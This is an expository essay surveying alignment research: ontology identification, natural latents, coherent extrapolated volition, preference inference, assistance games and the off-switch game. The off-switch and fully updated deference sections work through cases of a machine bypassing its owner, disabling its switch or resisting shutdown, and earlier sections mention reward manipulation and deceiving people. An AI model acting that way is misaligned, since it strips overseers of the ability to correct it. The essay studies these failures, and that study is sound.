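Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* sets aside the complications of human values by giving the machine a goal that seems easy to define. The machine is a diamond maximiser, an agent that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. It has as much computing power as it needs. The only problem left is its ontology, meaning the kinds of thing its world model treats as existing.

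The entry starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computer program that might be producing its sensory input. One of these programs may contain a perfect model of every atom nearby, but there is no general rule for finding what represents diamonds in an arbitrary program. Programmers understand the agent's webcam feed, so they could reward the agent for pictures of diamonds, but it would then arrange to see such pictures whether or not the diamonds were real.

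Suppose the programmers therefore restrict the agent to hypotheses they can read. Like physicists around 1900, the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, so every hypothesis describes a universe of classical atoms. The utility function measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms, labelled 6, that have four other carbon atoms as neighbours. The agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. None of its hypotheses describes such a world directly. The simplest one that fits the evidence is a universe of classical atoms containing a gigantic computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. So the agent tries to increase the amount of diamond in the supposed classical universe outside the simulation. Arbital does not claim to know how the agent would behave, but there is no reason to expect many diamonds.

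A person in this position would decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and carry on. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and treats it as an open problem. Writing the goal in terms of quantum fields would only postpone the problem, since physicists may find something more fundamental. A realistic machine would probably run into the problem long before it discovered new physics. It would think about aircraft in terms of wings and about chemistry in terms of atoms, and switching to a more efficient way of representing diamonds could break the link between that representation and its goal.

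Rebinding can also require a value judgement. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. The old definition doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, because it predates the discovery of neutrons. Arbital compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the parts that make up a human mind.

The machine could ask its programmers, but if its goal system defines programmers in terms of carbon atoms, it may no longer be able to find them. A commenter beneath the entry thinks this worry comes from the toy example. Whatever process taught the machine what a programmer is should still work after its beliefs about physics change, and its idea of a programmer would probably adjust along with its other beliefs. The commenter adds that hand-written definitions were never going to work anyway. This is a good reply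 about the machine's understanding, and it fits how developers now build AI systems, which learn their concepts from data. But it doesn't show that the machine's goal would adjust too, and the commenter grants that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world.

### Translating the goal into the new model

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tries to translate a goal from an agent's old model of the world into its new one. Defining the goal entirely in terms of sensory input would make this unnecessary, because the input stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects that option because the builder wants changes in the environment, and the agent may manipulate a signal about them.

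The method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action changes the state according to fixed probabilities, and each state produces a sensor reading. The agent has a utility function U over the states of its old model and now believes a new one. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. A new state is then worth the average value of the old states it maps to:

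value of new state s = sum over old states t of φ(t given s) × U(t)

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map, here called ψ, from old states to new ones, and looks for the pair that lets each model imitate the other best. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the answer back, the result should match the new model's own prediction. The reverse route should work too, and translated states should produce the right sensor readings. The search minimises the total mismatch:

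sum over actions of [D(T₁‖ψT₀φ) + D(T₀‖φT₁ψ)] + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ)

T₀ and T₁ are the old and new tables of how an action changes the state, and A₀ and A₁ are the tables of sensor readings. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a search for a way to match the new cells to the old ones, ten times from random starting points, and found several solutions. The best one matched the ends with the ends, the second cell with the old second cell and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle cell between the old second and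 third cells, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end keeps its value of 1 and every other cell is worth 0, which is the desired result.

The example works because the goal concerned a cell that the sensors identify. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would make the middle cell worth about 0.5, or half a success. An owner who wanted the agent exactly one step from the wall would consider the middle cell worthless, while an owner who wanted it near the centre of the corridor would prefer that cell to all the others. The map is the same for both owners, because de Blanc requires it to depend only on the structure of the two models.

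Even the best solution predicts some moves badly. When the agent steps right from the second of the five cells, it reaches the third, but de Blanc's maps, which make the prediction through the old model, give the third cell a probability of 28 per cent and the fourth about 72 per cent. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is too slow for large models. It also gives every state and action equal weight, however rarely they matter, and there is no argument that the maps that predict best also preserve what the owner wanted.

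### Trusting a model one does not share

Wentworth also thinks of the task as translating between two sets of concepts. Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, thinks this is close but not quite right because there may be no good translation, in which case a machine should fail gracefully instead of acting on the least bad one.

Demski also separates the mismatch of concepts from several problems that people tend to confuse with it: people lack the processing power to evaluate whole worlds, their behaviour is consistent with many different sets of values, and a machine that is unsure of their values may have an incentive to change them. Solving all of these would not remove the mismatch. A machine could hold an exact copy of a person's values and still be unable to act on it, because its model lacks the concepts the person thinks in.

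Demski's main example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists believe it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose people could not grasp this more detailed picture, and an AI modelled all the links between the phenomena but had no variable for depression. The AI could fall back on the crude human model and help less than it might. Or, much worse, it could aim to convince people that depression was cured.

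Demski proposes that the person's own beliefs should decide which model the AI relies on. The person should have reason to believe that the AI's estimate of how depressed someone is correlates robustly with how depressed they are. Correlation with the person's own estimate would be the wrong target, because the AI could achieve it by fooling the person. People already trust one another this way. A patient may think that a psychiatrist with an outstanding research record judges depression better than the patient can, without sharing or even understanding the psychiatrist's model.

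This answers the question of whose model to use better than translation does, but it relies heavily on the person's grounds for trust. A patient can judge the psychiatrist by their licence, their colleagues' opinions and the results of treatment. It is harder to get comparable evidence about a machine far more capable than the people judging it, and a machine that could influence their beliefs might win their trust without deserving it. Demski suggests that people could also examine the AI's design for signs that it is trying to fool them.

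Demski also gives a harder version of the ghost example, in which a community explains all its morality, including honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives, as a way to keep ancestors' ghosts happy. When its members learn that there are no ghosts, they might keep the morality and drop the explanation, drop everything the ghosts had justified, or try to work out which parts to keep. An AI might predict their first reaction correctly, but they wouldn't trust that reaction themselves and would want to think it through. One reader replies that real minds are rarely so fragile, since most of a person's values don't depend on any one belief. That seems right about ghosts, but it is less reassuring about the concept "person", because a great deal of human morality depends on it.

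### Natural latents

These difficulties would shrink if some human concepts were sure to have a counterpart in any good model of the world. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent can be certain that a concept of its own has a counterpart in another agent's model, without knowing how the other agent thinks. Alice and Bob, who could be a person and an AI, each model the same two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be two separate regions of a gas. They agree on the probability of everything they might observe there, but they may explain it with different latent variables.

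The result depends on two conditions that a latent variable Λ can satisfy:

- **Mediation.** To someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). The unknown bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls, because one batch helps to predict the other only through what it reveals about the bias.
- **Redundancy.** Each observable is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, since any one patch reveals the colour.

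A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable region gives nearly the same temperature, and regions far enough apart have almost nothing else in common.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice can then be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

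The "if" part holds because Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, so everything they have in common must pass through it. Alice can work out her latent from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent must contain it. For the "only if" part, Bob can choose X₁ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more from seeing it again. Alice's latent can be a function of that choice only if X₁ determines it. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so X₂ must determine Alice's latent too, which gives the redundancy condition.

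The theorem still holds when its conditions are only approximately true, and the errors stay small. In one example, Carol has a coin with an unknown bias, and she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is almost redundant, because the two batches nearly always have the same median.

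Someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median on average, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit. Most of this comes from coins that are nearly fair. A thousand flips pin down the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is a toss-up only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That covers about 6 per cent of the possible biases and gives roughly 0.06 bits. The theorem then limits how uncertain someone who knows the bias can be about the median:

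uncertainty ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

That is about the same uncertainty as in a yes-or-no question when one answer is 98.4 per cent likely. The translation works only from bias to median, because a median of heads does not distinguish a bias of 0.6 from one of 0.9. The median therefore does not mediate and is not a natural latent. When both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

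The theorem guarantees less than the word "translation" suggests. Bob can use X₁ as a latent, so Bob's model of the gas might just record every molecule in one region. Temperature is a function of that record, but nothing in Bob's model has to represent temperature, and the theorem doesn't help anyone find the function or compute it. Wentworth and Lorell have a less formal reason to expect that a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to use a natural latent, which is the smallest variable that mediates between the observables.

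### When the conditions fail

Natural latents often do not exist. Exact redundancy requires f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) to be equal every time. If every combination of X₁ and X₂ has some chance of occurring, only a constant latent meets this requirement, and a constant conveys nothing. People's height and weight are correlated, for instance, but no quantity both accounts for the correlation and can be worked out exactly from height alone and also from weight alone. Interesting cases must therefore be approximate, and Wentworth and Lorell say that even an approximate natural latent need not exist.

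Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they observe. A die's bias is close to a natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls, but not over individual rolls, because a single roll gives much less information about the bias than 500 do. For a gas, separate regions of space are an obvious choice for X₁ and X₂, but the choice is much less obvious for friendship.

The agreement on predictions has to be closer than one might expect. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell describe a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 10¹⁵. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, yet the first agent has a natural latent that contains the entire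 million-bit message, while the second has one that contains no information.

This is less alarming for agents that have seen the same evidence, because a single message through the channel would show them which was right. It matters more for a machine that is still learning, since a small amount of evidence could drastically change its concepts. One reader thought concepts should change this way, because a short paper that decides between two theories of the brain can reorganise its readers' concepts too. Wentworth and Lorell later found a way to construct natural latents that gives a general bound on the disagreement, though the bound gets looser as the number of observables grows.

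Another limitation is that a natural latent treats everything the observables share as a single lump. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation divides this shared information into parts. Demski's introduction to the theory, *Condensation* (2025), compares it to an information desk where clerks fetch every notebook relevant to a visitor's questions. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerks fetch as little text as possible. Material that several answers have in common therefore goes in its own notebook, so fluid mechanics and population dynamics share one on differential equations. Eisenstat proved that two people who organise the same material nearly perfectly will have approximately matching concepts. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the corresponding result for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's.

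Condensation also has limits. Demski notes that a nearly perfect arrangement is not always possible and that the theory ignores the computation required. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat wants less artificial examples than the current ones, which involve sums of dice rolls. In a picture of a tree, one variable might describe the tree's rough shape and others its branches, but information about the two gets mixed up when their scales are close. In a related case, a random walk, Eisenstat expects each concept in one model to depend on a few concepts in the other, without a one-to-one match. A goal about a single human concept would then have to refer to some combination of the machine's concepts.

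### How far concepts converge in practice

Minds do seem to share many concepts, whatever the theorems leave open. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so five labelled examples can distinguish at most 32 possible meanings. But there are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ ways to sort even ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white pictures into those a word applies to and those it doesn't. A child who learns "dog" from five examples must have narrowed down the candidates almost completely before hearing the word.

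Neural networks provide similar evidence. Researchers have found many interpretable features inside them, and can often merge networks or graft parts of one onto another. Wentworth and Lorell also cite 2024 work by Huh and colleagues suggesting that different networks largely converge on common internal representations, and conclude that convergence is the default, at least to a large extent.

This is good evidence about systems that learn from similar data. Humans share a brain design, and developers train most large networks on text and images that people made. The evidence is weaker for a system that goes on to learn mainly from its own experiments. Shared concepts also don't remove Wentworth's original problem. A network that has learned from human writing can represent both whether people are happy and whether an observer would judge them to be happy. When observers are wrong, their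 labels will fit the second concept better than the first.

There is little evidence about the concepts that matter most for human values. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) says that work on natural latents keeps using gases, dogs, coins and trees as examples, and very rarely deals with friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. Its readers suggested some difficult cases. Rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Someone who puts down poisoned bait deceives the ants that carry it home, but few would call this dishonest, because people don't think of ants as creatures they communicate with. The reader who suggested this case worried that a superintelligent AI might think of people in the same way.

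In a comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Yudkowsky says he would not be surprised to find an AI with thoughts specifically about electrons, because such concepts depend on the environment. He expects the least overlap between human and AI concepts where the concepts are reflective, meaning that they depend partly on the mind that uses them. For example, a machine for which nothing takes effort might have no concept of "easy to understand". Yudkowsky regards both human values and corrigibility as heavily reflective.

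One reply is that an AI that predicts people needs to represent their values, because those values influence what they do. It is easier to predict students' mistakes on a maths problem if one knows the right answer. Similarly, it is easier to predict people's clumsy attempts to say what they value if one knows what they mean. Another commenter argues that a machine with completely alien concepts could not understand human books and would have to rebuild science from scratch. That is a fair point against total alienness, but it does not refute Yudkowsky's position, which allows for shared concepts in physics.

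Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent and considers a 99 per cent chance of doom reasonable if it is correct. Steering would offer little protection in that case, because an instruction to accept correction from humans also depends on what the AI takes its words to refer to. An AI that wanted to keep "humans" around, as it understood the word, might replace them with something that fitted its concept but needed fewer resources. Yudkowsky guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether training could reliably make an AI pursue a concept it already had. Wentworth doubted that guess, because he had no more faith than Yudkowsky in training to do this.

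## Pointing at people's wishes instead of a described outcome

A designer can tell the machine to do what people want and leave it to find out what that is, instead of describing a good outcome in advance. But "what people want" needs a definition too. People want things because of false beliefs, they have desires they would rather not have, and their wishes conflict.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

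*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the most ambitious definition. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would choose after certain improvements.

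The extrapolation gives people more knowledge, which is enough to correct Fred's choice of box. It also lets them think faster, since a week's thought might reveal a much simpler way to reach a banana than the one they first had in mind. Yudkowsky also asks what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The extrapolation also has to include people's influence on one another, because nobody's views develop in isolation.

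Extrapolation can go wrong in several ways. Yudkowsky calls it "spread" when the result is unpredictable and "muddle" when it contradicts itself, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a result at a short distance, but at a long distance they would find their own volition incomprehensible.

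The AI would act only where people's volitions cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly disagree. This differs from a majority vote, because a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing it about. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, that is a fair reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them. Where the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

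Yudkowsky had doubts about some of these rules before finishing the essay, and meant the whole scheme only as a starting point. The AI would first work out what procedure people would want it to follow, which might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. A fixed list of moral principles could not be corrected this way if the people who wrote it chose badly. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to promote glorious deaths in battle. The entry also expresses the hope that rivals could agree on the procedure before anyone knows its results, much as two physicists who disagree about the electron's mass can agree on how to weigh the evidence.

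### Why Yudkowsky would build a task AI first

By the time of the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky saw coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a project's second advanced AI. The first should probably be a task AI that does one fairly simple job, large enough to remove the immediate danger from other projects. Extrapolating volitions is an open-ended mission without human correction, and its goal partly refers to itself. Even what it means for people to "know more" is hard to define without relying on values. The designers might first need to build a system that learns goals, then teach it to do what they mean, and then ask it to extrapolate. He thought they were unlikely to get all of this right on the first attempt.

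People's volitions might also fail to cohere. Arbital answers that the AI should act only where people agree, such as on not wanting to die, and not where they differ, such as on pizza toppings. If people's volitions don't agree even on not wanting to die under some definition, its designers have probably chosen a silly definition. Trying another definition is reasonable after one failure, but the entry itself warns against doing so a dozen times. The version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws nobody could see.

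A note added in 2023 describes a hidden flaw in one of the entry's suggestions. The entry had suggested that volitions might bargain in a kind of parliament, as Bostrom had proposed, so that a few people who care a great deal about animals could protect them. If the bargaining fails, a randomly chosen person decides everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives spiteful people a lot of power. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if the other 99 per cent would all choose heaven for everyone, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. They would do better to give the spiteful 1 per cent all the world's resources in exchange for no hell. Yudkowsky accepted the point and added that anyone who could miss it, possibly including himself, is not reliable enough to implement the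 scheme.

### Preferences and mistakes look alike from outside

To extrapolate Fred's volition, a machine has to determine that asking for box A was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it cannot do this from behaviour alone. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's good sense and biases. Even if the machine is given what the person would do in every situation, which is more evidence than any real machine could have, it still has to divide that behaviour into p and R.

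Take someone who always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers tea and chooses perfectly | 1 | 0 | Take the highest reward |
| Prefers coffee and chooses as badly as possible | −1 | 0 | Take the lowest reward |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Take tea regardless |

The first two rows always give the same prediction, because the option with the highest R also has the lowest −R. More observations therefore cannot distinguish a perfect maximiser of R from a perfect minimiser of −R. Asking the person doesn't help by itself, because an answer is also behaviour, and a perfect minimiser would give the wrong one. But a machine that accepted the second row would take the tea away and bring coffee.

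When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. The second row differs from the first by only two minus signs, so their programs are almost equally long in any reasonable programming language. The true account may even be longer than the third row, which needs hardly more than a record of the behaviour, because a true account has to describe each of a person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument that the true account is longer is informal, but the explanations with R and −R are almost equally simple whether or not it holds.

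Behaviour and simplicity aren't enough to determine what people want, so some further assumption is needed. Many methods assume that people choose roughly well and make random mistakes, more often when little is at stake. This rules out the possibility that people perfectly minimise what they want, but real mistakes are often systematic. Under this assumption, someone who means to save but spends the money every month looks like someone who doesn't want savings. Researchers can model particular biases, such as short-sightedness, but then they have to decide which habits count as biases.

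People make such judgements about one another and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what behaviour is sensible and which wants are likely. An AI could adopt these assumptions, perhaps from human writing, where people often explain one another's mistakes. But the assumptions vary between cultures, and even one person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

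The machine could also examine what happens inside a person's brain to infer their goal. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob, has a strong hand and decides to call. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob will probably lose. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. She makes the same call in both cases, though the goals are opposites. If Alice were a program, one could read the code to see whether the decision used the cards or Bob's manner. With a human brain, one would first have to know which activity represents the cards, and finding that out is the pointers problem again.

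### Assistance games

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and several colleagues proposed designing machines to be uncertain about the human preferences they are meant to satisfy. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three principles behind the approach. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

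*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns these ideas into a game between a human and a robot, now often called an assistance game. Both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible reward functions and revises them as it watches the human. If it sees that people want coffee in the morning, it should learn to bring them coffee rather than copy their desire and want coffee itself.

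Since both players gain when the robot understands the human, the human has a reason to teach it. In one example, the human can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. A robot that assumes people always act as they would alone will misread such teaching.

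Solving assistance games takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced this computation by an exponential factor and allowed for humans who are not perfectly rational. The machine still needs information about people's wishes, and Marklund and colleagues point out that their lower bound also applies to an objective inferred from people's choices. In the earlier worked example, that would mean at least 2.3 million yes-or-no choices. An assistance game can spread these choices over the machine's working life, and the machine can ask first about what matters most.

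### Why an uncertain machine would let itself be switched off

An ordinary optimiser has a reason to disable its off switch, because it usually can't achieve its objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues show how uncertainty can reverse this. A machine considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off.

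Suppose the machine is thinking of painting its owner's car pink. It believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the owner would like this, which would be worth 10, and a 20 per cent chance that the owner would hate it, which would be worth −20. If the owner knows their own mind and acts on it, the options are worth:

- **Acting at once:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- **Switching itself off:** 0
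- **Proposing and waiting:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting gains 4 over the next best option, because the owner will stop the machine in exactly the cases where acting would do harm. The general formula for a rational human is:

gain from waiting = the smaller of (chance of a good result × its average benefit) and (chance of a bad result × its average harm)

Here the gain from leaving the switch working is the smaller of 8 and 4. Both numbers are positive as long as the machine gives each result some probability, so it does better to leave the switch working, however confident it is.

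This depends on the owner's decision carrying information about what the owner wants. If lightning switched the machine off half the time, regardless of the car's colour, waiting would be worth only 2, and the machine would do better to act at once.

### When people err or the machine is nearly certain

Now suppose the owner sometimes gives the wrong answer, with the same probability whether or not they want a pink car. In the table, the benefit is still 10 and the harm is still 20, and only the machine's confidence that the owner would like the result varies. A negative gain means the machine prefers to bypass its owner.

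| Machine's confidence | Gain, owner never errs | Gain, owner errs 5% of the time | Error rate at which the gain vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 3.4 | 33% |
| 95% | 1 | 0.48 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.2 | −0.31 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | −0.48 | 0.2% |

At complete certainty the gain is zero even with a perfect owner, and any chance of error makes it negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version for a machine whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

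gain = σ² × (average responsiveness of the human's approval to the action's value) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the machine's best guess)

The second term is what the machine would lose if the human overruled it at random. The first term offsets that loss. It grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the action's real value.

A machine shouldn't always defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that a machine may handle data faster than people, as in millisecond share trading, but know less about what they want. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli and colleagues found that a machine with a good model of an imperfect human can serve that person better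 by acting on their underlying preferences than by obeying. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that, by the same argument, the machine that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from them.

A machine has a stronger reason to defer to people when it is less certain of their wishes, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that some uncertainty is necessary for deference if the human is only partly rational. But in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it easier to correct but less useful, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

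In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that deference is less secure than the theorem suggests. In one example, adapted from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers are misleading, Rob does better to book without asking. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Telling Rob to ignore these possibilities would leave it with a poor model of people and make it worse at many real tasks.

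Rob can also value what Alice says without obeying her. If 2 per cent of Alice's answers are misleading, Rob's estimate of the hotel's value after a refusal is still about +2.8, so it would take the refusal into account and still book. In the original game, valuing the human's answer means obeying it, because a refusal from a rational human proves that the action is bad.

Neth also worries that machines may not choose to learn at all. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. A designer may prefer a machine that gives extra weight to worst cases, and such a machine can rationally refuse evidence that might mislead it. Following the standard rule exactly is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic machine could not be certain of following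 it. Neth sees a dilemma for provable safety, since strong assumptions yield theorems that may not apply to real machines and weak ones yield few guarantees.

This refutes the guarantee but doesn't show how often deference would fail, which depends heavily on what the machine believes about the worst case. If the harm in the pink-car example were 2,000 instead of 20, a machine 99 per cent confident of a good result would rather ask than act or switch itself off, even if its owner gave the wrong answer almost a third of the time. The danger comes from a machine that is wrongly sure nothing terrible can happen. Neth makes a related point about another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. If Rob is confident enough that people would approve, it will carry out the plan without asking. The designer therefore has to write down the right prior,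 meaning the machine's initial probabilities for what people want, instead of the right reward function.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the off switch is the machine's only source of information about its objective. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide what to do. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to the whole approach.

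In its example, the AI considers three utility functions and believes that people know which is correct. It starts to pursue the first, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It infers that the first is wrong and that the other two are equally likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI can achieve 100 by pursuing the right function, 0 by pursuing the wrong one, and 50 by its best compromise between the two. People left to themselves would achieve 60, since they are less capable but know what they want. Among these options, the AI should accept shutdown.

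But it could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is correct, and then pursue that one for a score of 100. Even if it expected to pick the right function only 70 per cent of the time, its expected score would be 70, which is still better than 60. If the AI can foresee that it will one day have no reason to defer, it has a reason to resist shutdown even before it finishes learning.

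Making the AI's uncertainty impossible to resolve would not fix this. The AI had a reason to defer only if people's behaviour reflected the correct function, and in that case it can learn the function by watching them. If no observation could settle which function is correct, the AI would average over the remaining possibilities and treat the average as a fixed goal.

The objection matters little if the AI ends up with the right values. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute between Yudkowsky's institute and Russell's centre at Berkeley, describes an AI with the wrong ones. This AI intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It might ask people and take their answers seriously. But every possibility it considers involves paperclips, so nothing people say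 or do, including reaching for the off switch, can persuade it to make something else.

Russell's side aims to avoid this case. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, co-written by Russell, ends by proposing machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". Until a machine converges, its uncertainty gives it a reason to be careful. Once it has converged, people lose nothing if it stops deferring to them about their values. It may still have a reason to defer, because *The Off-Switch Game* notes that even a machine that knows someone's utility function exactly may lack some fact about the world that the person knows. This reason weakens as the machine comes to know more than people do about nearly everything.

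Arbital grants that an AI that reliably learned human values from the available evidence would solve most of the problem. Such an AI would also be cautious while learning, once it understood that the world is fragile and that waiting would improve its judgement. The dispute is over whether anyone can specify such an AI. According to Arbital, every formal proposal as of 2017 had failed almost immediately.

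Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that no amount of behavioural evidence will identify what people want without further assumptions, even if the builder starts with a prior broad enough to include the truth. A mild assumption is enough in the extreme case, where the AI has to tell a reward function R from its opposite, −R. An AI that gives 99 per cent probability to R and 1 per cent to −R will act as if it were maximising 0.98 × R, which leads to the same choices as R. The harder cases are ordinary ones, where the AI has to decide whether a lifelong habit, a religious duty or a refusal to be improved is something a person wants or a mistake. If the builder's assumptions lead it to the wrong answer, the AI may also treat an attempt to switch it off as a mistake.

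## Getting a chosen goal into a trained system

In the designs behind most of the theorems above, the programmer writes the goal into the agent, so pointing the agent would require only choosing a goal and expressing it in terms the machine can represent. Developers of neural networks instead choose a training objective, which scores behaviour, and a learning algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to improve the score. Once training ends, the weights determine how the network acts, and the objective no longer plays any part. Many different computations, with different motives behind them, can produce the same high-scoring behaviour.

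### Inner alignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave this problem its usual vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They use "optimiser" narrowly, to mean a system that internally searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser in this sense because its designer did the searching. An image classifier generally isn't one either, although a search produced it.

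Training might produce a network that runs its own search, because searching helps with the task. There are then two optimisers, the learning algorithm and the network, and each has an objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is a proposed opposite of "meta"). Outer alignment means making the training objective match what the developers want. Inner alignment means making the network's own objective match the training objective.

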